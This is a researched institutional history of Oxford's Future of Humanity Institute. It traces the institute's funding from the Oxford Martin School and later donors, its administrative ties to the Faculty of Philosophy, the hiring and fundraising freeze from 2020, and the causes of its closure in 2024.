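# The Oxford Martin School and the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024: funding, administration and closure

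## How FHI was set up between the school and the Faculty of Philosophy

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford where staff studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of human extinction and the effects of technologies such as artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. It began with Bostrom, three researchers and a grant meant to last three years, and had about 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) made the institute widely known for its work on the dangers of advanced AI.

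Two Oxford bodies were involved in FHI from the start. The Oxford Martin School ("the school"), originally called the James Martin 21st Century School, funds interdisciplinary research teams inside the university and provided FHI's first money. The Faculty of Philosophy ("the faculty"), a department in Oxford's Humanities Division, housed FHI and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. People have described FHI as part of the school and as part of the faculty, and documents support both descriptions.

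Most of the detail about FHI's early years comes from people who worked there. The fullest account is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires and stayed to the end, and he warned that his history would be neither unbiased nor complete. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), by the journalist Tom Ough, draws heavily on interviews with Bostrom, Sandberg and other former staff.

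### James Martin's gift

James Martin was a British-born computing entrepreneur who had studied at Keble College, Oxford. He wrote more than 100 books, including *The Wired Society*, which anticipated the personal computer and the internet in the late 1970s. Later he became preoccupied with whether humanity would survive the 21st century. In March 2004 he promised Oxford £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, according to Times Higher Education's *Student largesse* (2004). In June 2005 he gave far more to set up a school. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*, this was the largest donation in the university's history of more than 900 years.

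Accounts differ on the size of the endowment. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* puts it at £60 million and reports that Oxford had invested the money to yield about £3 million a year in perpetuity. The Oxford Martin School, looking back in 2010, gave a figure of $100 million. Ough gives more than £70 million.

These figures are almost certainly the same sum converted at different exchange rates. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) gave the gift as £60 million and $100 million, or about $1.67 to the pound. By March 2009 the pound had fallen, and the news site edie converted the same $100 million to £71 million, or about $1.41 to the pound. A year later, *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure* (Newman, 2010) gave it as £66 million. So "over £70 million" looks like a dollar figure converted years later, and £60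 million is the better guide to what Oxford thought it was getting in 2005.

In March 2009 Martin pledged another $50 million, on condition that other donors match it within a year, and 30 of them did. This pledge was in addition to his founding gift (Newman, 2010, *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*). After his death in 2013, the student newspaper Cherwell reported that his donations to Oxford greatly exceeded £100 million, a total that includes both gifts.

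### A hub and its spokes

The school was unusual for Oxford. CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, an article from the European Union's research news service, describes it as a "hub" with "changeable spokes". The hub was to be small, with a director, a few administrators and around ten fellows from inside and outside the university. The spokes were research institutes, each working on its own subject. The first included institutes on ageing, environmental change and the future of the mind.

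All but one of the spokes received funding for only three years, on the strength of project outlines with clearly defined objectives. The exception was Martin's earlier Institute for Science and Civilisation, which was supposed to pull the others' work together. The endowment was permanent, but the school was designed for its spokes to change, so an institute such as FHI could stop receiving the school's money after some years without having fallen out with anyone.

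The school also had no buildings for its institutes. Grace Haydon, a press officer at Oxford, told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way", without a central physical base. The Independent similarly described a small staff that would commission research from leaders in their fields. Such a body can choose what to fund, but it needs someone else to provide desks and handle appointments.

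### How Bostrom won a place

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy. He was already writing about existential risks, those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and was a leading figure in transhumanism, the movement to use technology to radically improve human biology. He had come across Martin before, and Martin also produced a documentary featuring him. Ough reports that Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which handles donations.

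According to a story told by FHI staff, Oxford liked to seat donors next to exciting academics at dinner, and Bostrom talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism. One FHI veteran told Ough that Martin was "blown away", though Ough marks the anecdote as second-hand. Martin is dead, and Bostrom can no longer recall when each dinner took place and says there was no single turning point. The two men plausibly got on over dinner, but it is unclear whether this decided anything, since Bostrom also had to go through the development office and the school was choosing its institutes on written outlines.

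A small part of Martin's gift went to the new institute, enough to fund a few people for three years. The school extended its support more than once and, by Sandberg's figures, had paid about £2.5 million by 2014. It is less well documented why the institute was placed under the Faculty of Philosophy. The likeliest reason is that Bostrom already worked there, and a virtual school had to place its institutes somewhere.

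### Money, name and control

This arrangement makes it necessary to separate three ways in which FHI could be tied to a larger body.

- **Funding** is money for FHI's work, whoever administers it.
- **Affiliation** is being publicly described as part of a body. It need not bring money or power.
- **Administrative control** is the power to approve posts, contracts, grants and fundraising.

In many university departments all three go together, but at FHI they were separated almost immediately, as its early web page and job notices show.

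On his first web page for the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom described the institute as newly established and "set up as part of" the James Martin School, and he did not mention the Faculty of Philosophy. The page is undated, but he gave the institute's future web address as oxfhi.ox.ac.uk, and its site was running at fhi.ox.ac.uk by October 2005, so he probably wrote the page in the institute's first few months. He listed four research programmes: global catastrophic risks, maximising human potential, the ethics and public perception of human enhancement, and the impact of future technologies. He also said that jobs would be advertised soon.

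The Faculty of Philosophy took part in hiring FHI's researchers. Sandberg came to Oxford for his interview in July 2005, weeks after news of Martin's gift. He told Ough that it took place in the faculty's Ryle Room, where he explained neuroscience to the faculty staff assessing him. He got the job and started in January 2006. Sandberg also writes in his own history that some early appointments had to satisfy "outside faculty members" on the panels. That phrase could mean academics from any department, so it shows only that FHI did not choose its researchers alone. The interview is stronger evidence that the faculty helped judge candidates, but it does not show who paid them.

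The Future of Humanity Institute's *Postdoctoral Research Fellowship* (2009), a September 2009 job notice that a newspaper reprinted, has the most exact wording. It describes FHI as "part of" the school and "hosted by" the faculty. The post was also tied to both. The successful candidate would be titled James Martin Research Fellow, after the donor, and would work on FHI's subjects, assist Bostrom, and help the Faculty of Philosophy with examining and administration when required. The notice gave applicants a philosophy contact address.

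Two job notices from 2012 are headed "University of Oxford", followed by "Faculty of Philosophy" on one line and "The Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford Martin School" on the next. Sandberg (2012), in *Oxford*, forwarded the January notice, for a three-year fellowship on machine superintelligence, to a transhumanist mailing list. Sandberg (2012), in *New position with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, passed on the second in February, for a shorter fellowship on the social and economic effects of new technology. Both posts belonged to the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom directed and the school had funded since 2011. The programme's manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, listed both the school and the faculty in his signature.

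The January notice also has the reference number HUM/11042F/E, and the February notice has HUM/11043F/E. HUM probably stands for "Humanities", the division to which the faculty belongs. In October 2011 the faculty advertised a post unconnected with FHI or the school, the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Fellow in Contemporary Metaphysics*, with the reference HUM/10131F/E. The two jobs in a school-funded programme therefore had references in the same format as an ordinary philosophy job, which is good evidence that the Humanities Division handled the recruitment for all three.

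The legal employer was the university, to which both the school and the faculty belonged. The prefix of a reference number does not show who had the final say on a candidate or where the salary came from. For example, the European Research Council supported the metaphysics project, but the faculty hosted it, and the fellow might have to lecture and examine for the faculty. FHI's position was common in this respect among researchers on outside money. The two 2012 fellowships had consecutive reference numbers, although one carried Alexander Tamas's name and the other James Martin's.

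Later recruitment is consistent with this reading. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Senior Research Scholar*, a job description for a two-year post, lists the division as "Humanities" and the department as "Faculty of Philosophy". FHI appears in the header only as the location. According to *The Future of Humanity Institute is hiring*, applicants could find another vacancy by choosing "Philosophy Faculty" from the list of departments on Oxford's recruitment site.

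FHI was therefore administratively tied to the faculty from the beginning, not transferred to it from the school later. It is harder to tell how much this tie burdened FHI in its early years. Sandberg's main complaint about that period is the shortage of money. He recalls that researchers felt they had to write papers other academics would recognise, and sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. But he places the "gradual suffocation" by faculty bureaucracy in FHI's final years.

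### What the school gave besides money

Sandberg writes that Martin's role, which went beyond funding, "cannot be overstated". Martin spoke up for FHI when he visited Oxford and took a special interest in its research. He attended its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, an early attempt to bring researchers on such risks together into a field. His view of the present century as "make or break" suited an institute that studied whether humanity would survive. Sandberg was a grateful beneficiary, but the school's director, Ian Goldin, also described Martin as "intimately involved with the school and our many programmes" in a tribute printed in Cherwell. When FHI moved to larger rooms around 2011, its central meeting room was called the James Martin Room, and staff hung his picture there after his death.

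Within the school, FHI's job was to look for long-term, overarching problems while the other institutes dealt with more specific ones. Membership gave its staff regular contact with people far outside philosophy. In its newsletter, the James Martin 21st Century School (2010) listed many institutes and programmes, including ones on the oceans, biodiversity, geoengineering and solar energy. Contact across fields was hard to find in Oxford, where faculties and colleges tend to keep to themselves, and Sandberg credits the school with overcoming some of that separation.

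Goldin also wanted research to be useful to governments. Sandberg recalls that excellent work was not enough under Goldin, and that researchers also had to answer the "so what?" question by explaining how their findings could change anything. If they could, the school was willing to support policy outreach around the world. Sandberg remembers this as a help to FHI's ambitions rather than a burden. A funder that asks such questions influences what people work on, but this is different from deciding whether a researcher may have a contract.

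FHI's closest day-to-day contact was with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had opened in 2003. Heather Bradshaw-Martin, then at the centre, helped to set FHI up and listed a page of possible names for it in her notebook. Sandberg describes FHI as incubating "inside and alongside" the centre, and from 2006 to 2008 the two worked together on an EU-funded project on the ethics of cognitive enhancement. For the first years they shared offices in Littlegate House, a block on St Ebbe's Street that housed many small university research groups. They remained close until FHI moved across the city to Trajan House in 2021.

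## How FHI's money moved from the school to outside donors

For its first ten years FHI depended mainly on the school. In its last years it depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In between, an insurance company, the European Research Council and an AI research programme backed by Elon Musk all put in money. Sandberg gives the main sums in his history:

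| Years | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | The school: first grant and extensions | £1.3m | Starting and running FHI |
| 2012–2014 | The school: Future Technology programme | £1.2m | Long-range technological change and its social effects |
| 2012–2014 | A private donor | £225,000 | Supplement to the Future Technology programme |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, an insurer | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
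| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 | Donations |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | AI research |
| 2015 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions about uncertain catastrophic risks |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.3m | AI, biosecurity and training researchers |

He wrote the list after FHI had closed and attached no accounts, but where the funders published their own, those figures are close to his.

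### What the 60% figure covers

Sandberg also says that 60% of FHI's funding for 2005–2016 came from the school, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares match only the first five rows of the table. In those rows, the school's two grants come to £2.5m, Amlin's money to £0.9m and the private gifts to £985,000, which are 57%, 21% and 22% of a total just under £4.4m. If the £760,000 from individuals already includes the £225,000 supplement, the split is 60%, 22% and 18%. Both splits match his figures when rounded to the nearest 10%.

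This excludes other funders, but some did pay for FHI's work in those years. The EU supported ENHANCE, the project FHI shared with the Uehiro Centre. CORDIS lists what appears to be the same project, with Bristol as coordinator, but it is unclear how much money reached Oxford.

The two big awards of 2015 are also missing, probably because FHI spent most of that money later. Together they were worth about £2.6m at the exchange rates of the time. Adding them in full would bring the total to roughly £7m and cut the school's share to a little over a third. So "60% from the school" fairly describes FHI's funding up to about 2015, but it was out of date by 2016.

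Less is known about the private donors. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which draws on FHI's annual reports, lists the Bright Horizons Foundation and three unnamed philanthropists as donors in 2008–2009, and about ten gifts between 2008 and 2010. The £225,000 may have come from Alexander Tamas, whose name was on one of the programme's 2012 fellowships.

### When the school stopped paying

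The Oxford Martin School's dates differ from Sandberg's. Its web page on the institute, *The Future of Humanity Institute*, gives 2005 as the start of the school's funding and 2012 as the end of "direct funding". The school's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* dates the Future Technology programme from 2011 to 2015, whereas Sandberg dates it from 2012 to 2014.

The starting dates are easy to reconcile. The school set FHI up in 2005, but Sandberg did not arrive until January 2006, so there was little to pay for before then. Similarly, the programme began in 2011 but was still advertising for fellows in early 2012. The programme's end date is harder to explain. Sandberg may have counted budget years, so that a last year beginning in 2014 ran into 2015, but this is a guess. The gap is small and does not change the total.

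In October 2018 the Oxford Martin School wrote in *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) that it had funded FHI "until 2015", but its page about the institute gives the date as 2012. Both dates can be right, because the School's direct grant to FHI ended in 2012 and its grant for the programme that Bostrom directed alongside FHI ended in 2015.

The school's annual support grew in 2012. Its first £1.3m, spread over seven years, averaged a little under £190,000 a year. The next £1.2m averaged £400,000 a year on Sandberg's dates, or £300,000 if it covered the four years from 2011 to 2015. The school therefore paid more a year for Bostrom's research after its "direct funding" ended than before, and its support did not drop until 2015.

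The Oxford Martin School seems to have been pleased with what it got for the money. Its page about the programme described it as leading the academic study of the risks of AI. The programme's best-known results were *Superintelligence* and a paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which produced the widely quoted estimate that computers could take over 47% of American jobs.

### Did the school withdraw?

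Neither the Oxford Martin School nor Sandberg says why the school ended the funding. On its page about the institute, the school wrote only that "new donors continue to support its work". The best evidence of the school's motives is how it treated its other teams.

In *Ideas into Action*, the Oxford Martin School's report on its first ten years, director Ian Goldin described the school as a "kickstarter" for experimental research. He wrote that many programmes had since "matured into independently funded institutes", which let the school move on to new ideas. A list at the back gives the dates of school funding for 44 programmes, and that funding had ended for 15 of them. Ten of the 44 had started in 2005, and six of those ten no longer received school funding. The six included FHI and Julian Savulescu's institute for science and ethics, both of which stopped receiving the school's money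 in 2012.

The school put £50m into 45 teams over the decade, an average of about £1.1m each. Bostrom's two grants, of £1.3m and £1.2m, were both slightly above that average.

However, four of the institutes that began in 2005 still had school funding in 2015, so the school could support a team for ten years when it wanted to. Three of the four, which worked on ageing, migration and emerging infections, had each won funding for a new project in Martin's matched-funding challenge of 2009–2010. The fourth was Martin's own earlier institute. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Summer Newsletter 2010* (2010) lists all 19 winning projects, and none was FHI's. More than 35 teams had applied, but it is unclear whether FHI was one of them.

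This fits the Oxford Martin School's general preference for teams that could attract other people's money. Outside funders paid for most of the work it supported, though its ten-year report is inconsistent about how much they gave. On the finances page, the school counted £50m of its own spending and "a further £184m" that this had helped researchers to raise, which it called 268% leverage. If the £184m came on top of the £50m, the leverage was 368%. A figure of 268% makes sense if £184m was the total, with £134m from outside. That reading also fits Goldin's introduction, where he wrote that other funders had "more than tripled" the available resources.

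The school expressed the same preference in later calls for proposals. One, published by TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, with a deadline of February 2017, described the school's funding as "primarily a partnership scheme". It offered up to £1m per project over two to five years and favoured applicants who could find matching money. The Oxford Martin School's *Opportunities for research funding*, with a deadline of February 2026, offers £250,000 to £1m per programme, again over two to five years, and requires applicants to explain how their project would continue once the school's money ends. FHI's ten years and £2.5m look generous by comparison. Both calls came after the decisions about FHI, so they are evidence of the school's habits but not of what it told Bostrom.

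Martin's death in 2013 also explains little of the shift to outside donors. FHI lost its strongest advocate at the school, but its direct grant had already ended, and the programme's grant ran for another two years.

Most likely, the grants ran out and the school chose to spend its money on newer teams. In 2015 it began funding a separate programme on technology and employment under Frey and Osborne, which continued their work on automation. The school evidently did not object to everything that had come out of Bostrom's programme, and it may have found research on jobs easier to turn into policy advice than research on superintelligence. But there is no sign of a quarrel, and by 2015 FHI needed the school's money less.

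### "Parent organisation"

The school continued to describe FHI as its own after the direct grant ended. Its ten-year report profiles FHI first among its research teams. When the school reported that FHI had won some of Musk's money, it called FHI "the Oxford Martin School institute".

Oxford's press releases from 2015 vary in how they describe FHI's relationship to the school. On 1 July the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) introduced FHI as part of both the school and the faculty. A note at the end described it more carefully, as part of the faculty and "associated with" the school. The next day the school published almost the same story as *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), but described FHI only as "part of the Oxford Martin School". It used that description again in August.

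The school used its strongest wording in December, when it announced a new AI research centre in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) and called itself FHI's "parent organisation". FHI used the same phrase on its own website. The phrase is good evidence only that FHI was affiliated with the school. FHI's direct grant had ended three years earlier, the programme's grant ended that same year, and nothing in these stories suggests that the school could approve FHI's posts or contracts.

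By 2018 the Oxford Martin School was claiming less of FHI's funding as its own. When it reported Open Philanthropy's donation that October, it described the gift as the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy and did not count it as the school's. Its director, Charles Godfray, said he was delighted, and the school wrote that many FHI researchers kept "close collaborative links" with it.

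### The new donors

FHI's income rose sharply after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston, issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Leading AI researchers signed it, and Musk then committed $10m. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants, totalling about $7m over up to three years. Open Philanthropy had contributed $1,186,000 to the programme because, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, it saw more good proposals than FLI could afford to fund. Open Philanthropy was thus helping to pay for FHI's work two years before it made its first large grant to FHI.

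The largest award, $1.5m, went to Bostrom for a joint centre with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Oxford reported it as £1m. Two other FHI researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, won project grants, which presumably account for the rest of Sandberg's figure of $1.8m. Because FHI shared the centre with Cambridge, it may have received somewhat less than the full $1.8m.

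In August Bostrom won €2m from the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research. The Oxford Martin School reported in *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) that his team would look for a better guide than the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from a possibly disastrous activity until scientists understand it better. One of Bostrom's objections was that the research needed to gain that understanding can itself be dangerous, as with geoengineering experiments. FHI could spend the grant only on this project, which included case studies of geoengineering, biotechnology and AI.

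In December the Leverhulme Trust gave £10m for the new AI research centre in Cambridge. Four universities shared the centre, so FHI received only part of the money, and the size of its share is unclear.

Open Philanthropy began giving to FHI directly in 2016, with $115,652 to hire the biosecurity researcher Piers Millett. In March 2017 it gave £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) for general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017). FHI was then raising and spending about £1m a year, mostly from academic grants. Its other funders at the time were FLI, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals, but no longer the school.

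The 2018 grant was about eight times larger, but it came with more conditions. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy committed £6m up front, with the rest of the £13.3m "contingent on hiring". Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, of which it had committed $12,250,810 (between £9m and £10m). The two maximums differ by about £100,000, probably because Open Philanthropy updated the amount five times between November 2018 and January 2021. Much of the grant stayed unspent.

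Sandberg is therefore right about the two main grants, but Open Philanthropy gave FHI more. Its grants database lists eight grants to FHI, totalling about $20.4m. Besides those already mentioned, they include $939,263 for doctoral students, $1,586,224 and later $3,121,861 for training early-career researchers, $30,000 for a survey of economists and $400,000 for administration. Even allowing for unspent money, this was far more than the £2.5m the school had given over ten years.

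### What the money changed

Sandberg writes that "generous and unrestricted funding" left FHI free to do the work it thought mattered most. The 2017 grant was unrestricted, meaning that FHI could spend it on whatever it judged best. The 2018 grant was less flexible, because Open Philanthropy gave the money for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy (the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future), and tied much of it to particular teams. FHI wanted to study these subjects anyway, so the restrictions probably did not limit it much.

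This was still very different from FHI's early years, when it took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Sandberg quotes an old online comment, apparently written on FHI's behalf, that described a kind of trap in which potential donors might look at these projects and decide that FHI lacked focus. FHI's work for the insurer Amlin was one such compromise. Together they studied whether the insurance industry's reliance on the same few catastrophe models could cause a crisis, and by 2015 they had produced a scoring system for such risks. Sandberg considers this work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to another Oxford institute.

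FHI planned to put £1m of the 2017 grant into its reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327m, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Open Philanthropy explained that academic grants arrive irregularly. With more than a year's spending in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting for a grant decision, or keep a researcher on between grants.

Open Philanthropy thought that doubling FHI's budget might produce much less than double the results. It believed that much of the institute's best work came from Bostrom himself, whose salary other funders already covered, and that FHI's junior researchers got little guidance. It gave the money anyway, partly because it knew of no other group with a comparable record on AI strategy.

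FHI quickly outgrew its original team of Bostrom and three researchers. According to its *Annual Review 2016*, it expanded by a third that year, before either of Open Philanthropy's large grants, so the earlier donors deserve some of the credit. In 2017 political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to set up an AI governance programme, which became FHI's largest team. In 2018 FHI launched the Research Scholars Programme, led by Cotton-Barratt, which gave young researchers two years to explore the institute's subjects. FHI also began funding doctoral students from across the university, in fields from law to zoology.

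At its peak, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg remembers desks in every available space, standing-room-only research meetings and a tiny lunchroom full of conversation. He calls it a miracle that the operations staff kept things on track as well as they did.

The university continued to administer FHI after the new donors arrived. FHI's staff held university posts, and its accounts were inside the Faculty of Philosophy. Some money could bypass the university. For example, Open Philanthropy sent the $400,000 for administration through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. According to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*, another charity existed partly to support FHI's work. But FHI still needed the faculty to approve ordinary university posts and accept ordinary grants. As its budget grew, it had to ask more often. These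 approvals mattered more after the 2018 grant, because Open Philanthropy would release much of it only if FHI managed to hire.

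## The faculty's control over hiring and grants, and the freeze of 2020

By 2018 FHI had a donor willing to pay for many more researchers, but the donor could not put anyone on Oxford's payroll. For an ordinary university post, a gift had to pass through four stages before it became a salary:

1. The funder agreed to the grant.
2. The university accepted it.
3. The money reached FHI's account inside the Faculty of Philosophy.
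4. The faculty approved a post, and FHI filled it on a university contract at a university rate of pay.

A delay at any of the last three stages could leave FHI with money it was unable to use.

The best-known delay happened at the third stage. FHI staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Carrick Flynn, an FHI administrator with a Yale law degree, confirmed the number in an online discussion of Sandberg's history and said he had handled the emails himself. At five minutes each, they would have taken him about 26 hours.

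Flynn did not give the size of the grant, the date or the recipients of the emails. He was at FHI by 2017, so the episode probably came before the freeze. Some of the emails may have gone to finance staff outside the faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed the Future Technology programme, wrote in the same discussion that the administrative load "was not just about the faculty". Flynn was also joking about a single grant, and people usually joke about the worst cases.

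During the first wave of Covid-19, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project, which he then wanted to expand worldwide to warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough's magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (November 2024), the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers. The expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that academic grants move more slowly than a pandemic. Ough does not blame the freeze, which he says began in late 2020. The timing also makes it an unlikely cause, since a warning about the second wave would have been most useful before then.

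The fourth stage caused FHI the most lasting trouble. Sandberg writes that it was "nearly impossible" to arrange a senior post for someone whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He also complains that FHI could hardly hire anyone without a conventional academic background, which in some cases kept out people from under-represented groups. A former member of staff told Ough that FHI once lost a new hire because the faculty was slow.

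FHI had to hire often just to stay the same size because it relied on fixed-term contracts, most of which lasted two or three years. Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. He defends the practice, saying that Oxford made it practically impossible to fire people and that short contracts were therefore the only way to take a chance on someone unproven.

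### What the freeze covered

The freeze stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Sandberg writes that "Starting in 2020, the Faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring", and FHI's closing statement uses the same sentence, so the two accounts are not independent. Ough writes that the university froze hiring in "late 2020", which meant no new staff or research scholars, and he lists the fundraising freeze as a separate measure.

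The two accounts of the freeze are easy to reconcile on the date, and nearly as easy to reconcile on who was responsible, since the faculty is part of the university. Sandberg, who worked under the freeze, consistently attributes it to the faculty, so the faculty probably at least applied it. It is unclear whether the faculty acted alone or officials above it approved or ordered the freeze. Neither author cites a letter or meeting minutes.

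It is also unclear whether the freeze had a single starting point. Elsewhere in his history, Sandberg writes of "hiring freezes", in the plural. An FHI veteran told Ough about a shared document from 2019 in which staff listed threats to the institute's survival. Many of these suggested administrative trouble, including "the hiring freeze". Either staff saw a freeze coming a year early, or some limit on hiring already existed. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were increasing. Yet Ough also reports that the freeze came as a shock to FHI. Most likely, the restrictions tightened over a year or two and became general in late 2020.

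The faculty's restrictions were never quite total. Ough writes that the hiring freeze eased "every now and then on a negotiated basis", though he does not say how many people FHI could hire this way.

### How FHI shrank

A hiring freeze threatened FHI much sooner than it would a department of permanent staff, because FHI relied on short contracts. If 30% of staff stayed beyond their first contract, as Sandberg estimated, an institute of 40 people that hired nobody would shrink to about 12 once every first contract had run out. This is too pessimistic for FHI, where some senior researchers had been in post for years, but it shows roughly how quickly a freeze could shrink the institute. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal essay, Sandberg writes that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

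The AI governance team, FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration. He does not specify which ones, but the recent hiring freeze would have given a growing team an obvious reason to leave.

In June 2022 Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles, also left. By then FHI's headcount had fallen to what it was when she arrived in 2017, according to Ough, who gives no figure for either year. The governance team's move must account for a good part of the drop, and those researchers continued their work elsewhere. After Singh left, the faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. Singh had sometimes worked 22 hours a day, so the gap partly reflects how badly FHI was already stretched.

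Much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant also went unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring, and then to the freezes it imposed. Some of the shortfall therefore arose before 2020, while the faculty was apparently still willing to process FHI's posts but could not keep up with them. The fundraising freeze probably mattered less at first, because FHI already had more money than it could use.

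### Was the faculty hostile?

Neither Sandberg nor Ough cites a published account in which the faculty gives its reasons. Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with its short statement on the closure, which does not mention the freeze. The explanations below therefore come almost entirely from people who worked at FHI, and they disagree with each other.

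Every former member of staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to throttle FHI. Several said that relations got worse after Timpson arrived. Flynn wrote after the closure that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute, and one FHI alumnus wondered whether jealousy was a factor.

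There is good evidence that the faculty was slow, but much less that it was malicious. The change of chair in 2018 is hard to interpret because FHI received its largest grant and launched the Research Scholars Programme that same year, so any chair would have faced a surge of requests. A faculty that could not keep up might well have imposed a freeze without wishing the institute any harm, and the occasional exceptions suggest that it was still willing to negotiate. But a shortage of administrators does not obviously explain why the faculty banned fundraising or kept the limits in place for years. Some ill will by the end seems likely, though the evidence does not show that it came before the administrative problems.

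### FHI's own conduct

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years, thinks FHI caused much of this itself. Ough quotes him as writing that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small, such as using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges.

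Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that when he arrived in 2011, FHI staff regarded the faculty's head administrator as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they tried to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month to go through FHI's plans, and found that nearly all of them were possible if FHI followed the proper process or told the right person in advance. FHI had been making extra work for the administrator by not doing this. The administrator later worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and once spent Easter Monday sorting out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

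This is strong evidence that the faculty was not hostile in the early 2010s and that courtesy got results, but it is weaker evidence about 2020. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that the friction was later too entrenched for monthly meetings to fix. He thinks Oxford behaved very badly at points, though not much worse than one would expect of a very old and very large institution. Flynn, who also did the administrative work but more recently, blames Oxford more, and both men may be right about the years they saw.

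Sandberg is usually protective of FHI, so his admissions deserve some weight. "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", he writes. He adds that FHI several times seriously misjudged how people elsewhere in the university would take its messages.

FHI may have made one such misstep when it bypassed the faculty and asked Open Philanthropy to make the case to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, for giving FHI more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that Oxford did not welcome this. He places the request before August 2021 but does not give an exact date or report what Open Philanthropy said or what answer it got. FHI had an understandable reason to try, since much of its main donor's money was sitting unused. But the faculty probably disliked hearing that an outside funder wanted the head of the university to loosen the faculty's control over its own staff.

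### Bostrom's management

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle in tone but serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with his staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute.

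The letter then reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom considered it well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm" and said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

The freeze began months before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. It is useful as testimony about the preceding years from someone who had run one of FHI's largest programmes and who still thought, in 2024, that Bostrom had done a great job of building the institute. Other sources support it. By all accounts Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty, and Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, recalled knocking on his door only seven or eight times in five years. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who has become a critic of FHI, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher but a poor one in the head of an institute that had to deal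 with politics. Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that Bostrom's handling of the faculty would prove to be the biggest single cause of FHI's end.

However, Bostrom had behaved like this for years without provoking a freeze. When FHI had a handful of researchers, a capable manager such as Ó hÉigeartaigh could make up for a director who preferred to be left alone. This was much harder once FHI had 40 people. Sandberg concedes that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure with one that suited its size.

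### Too big for its hole

FHI's growth also changed its demands on Oxford. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef full of nooks where odd fish can thrive, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and had to enlarge it, which upset the neighbours.

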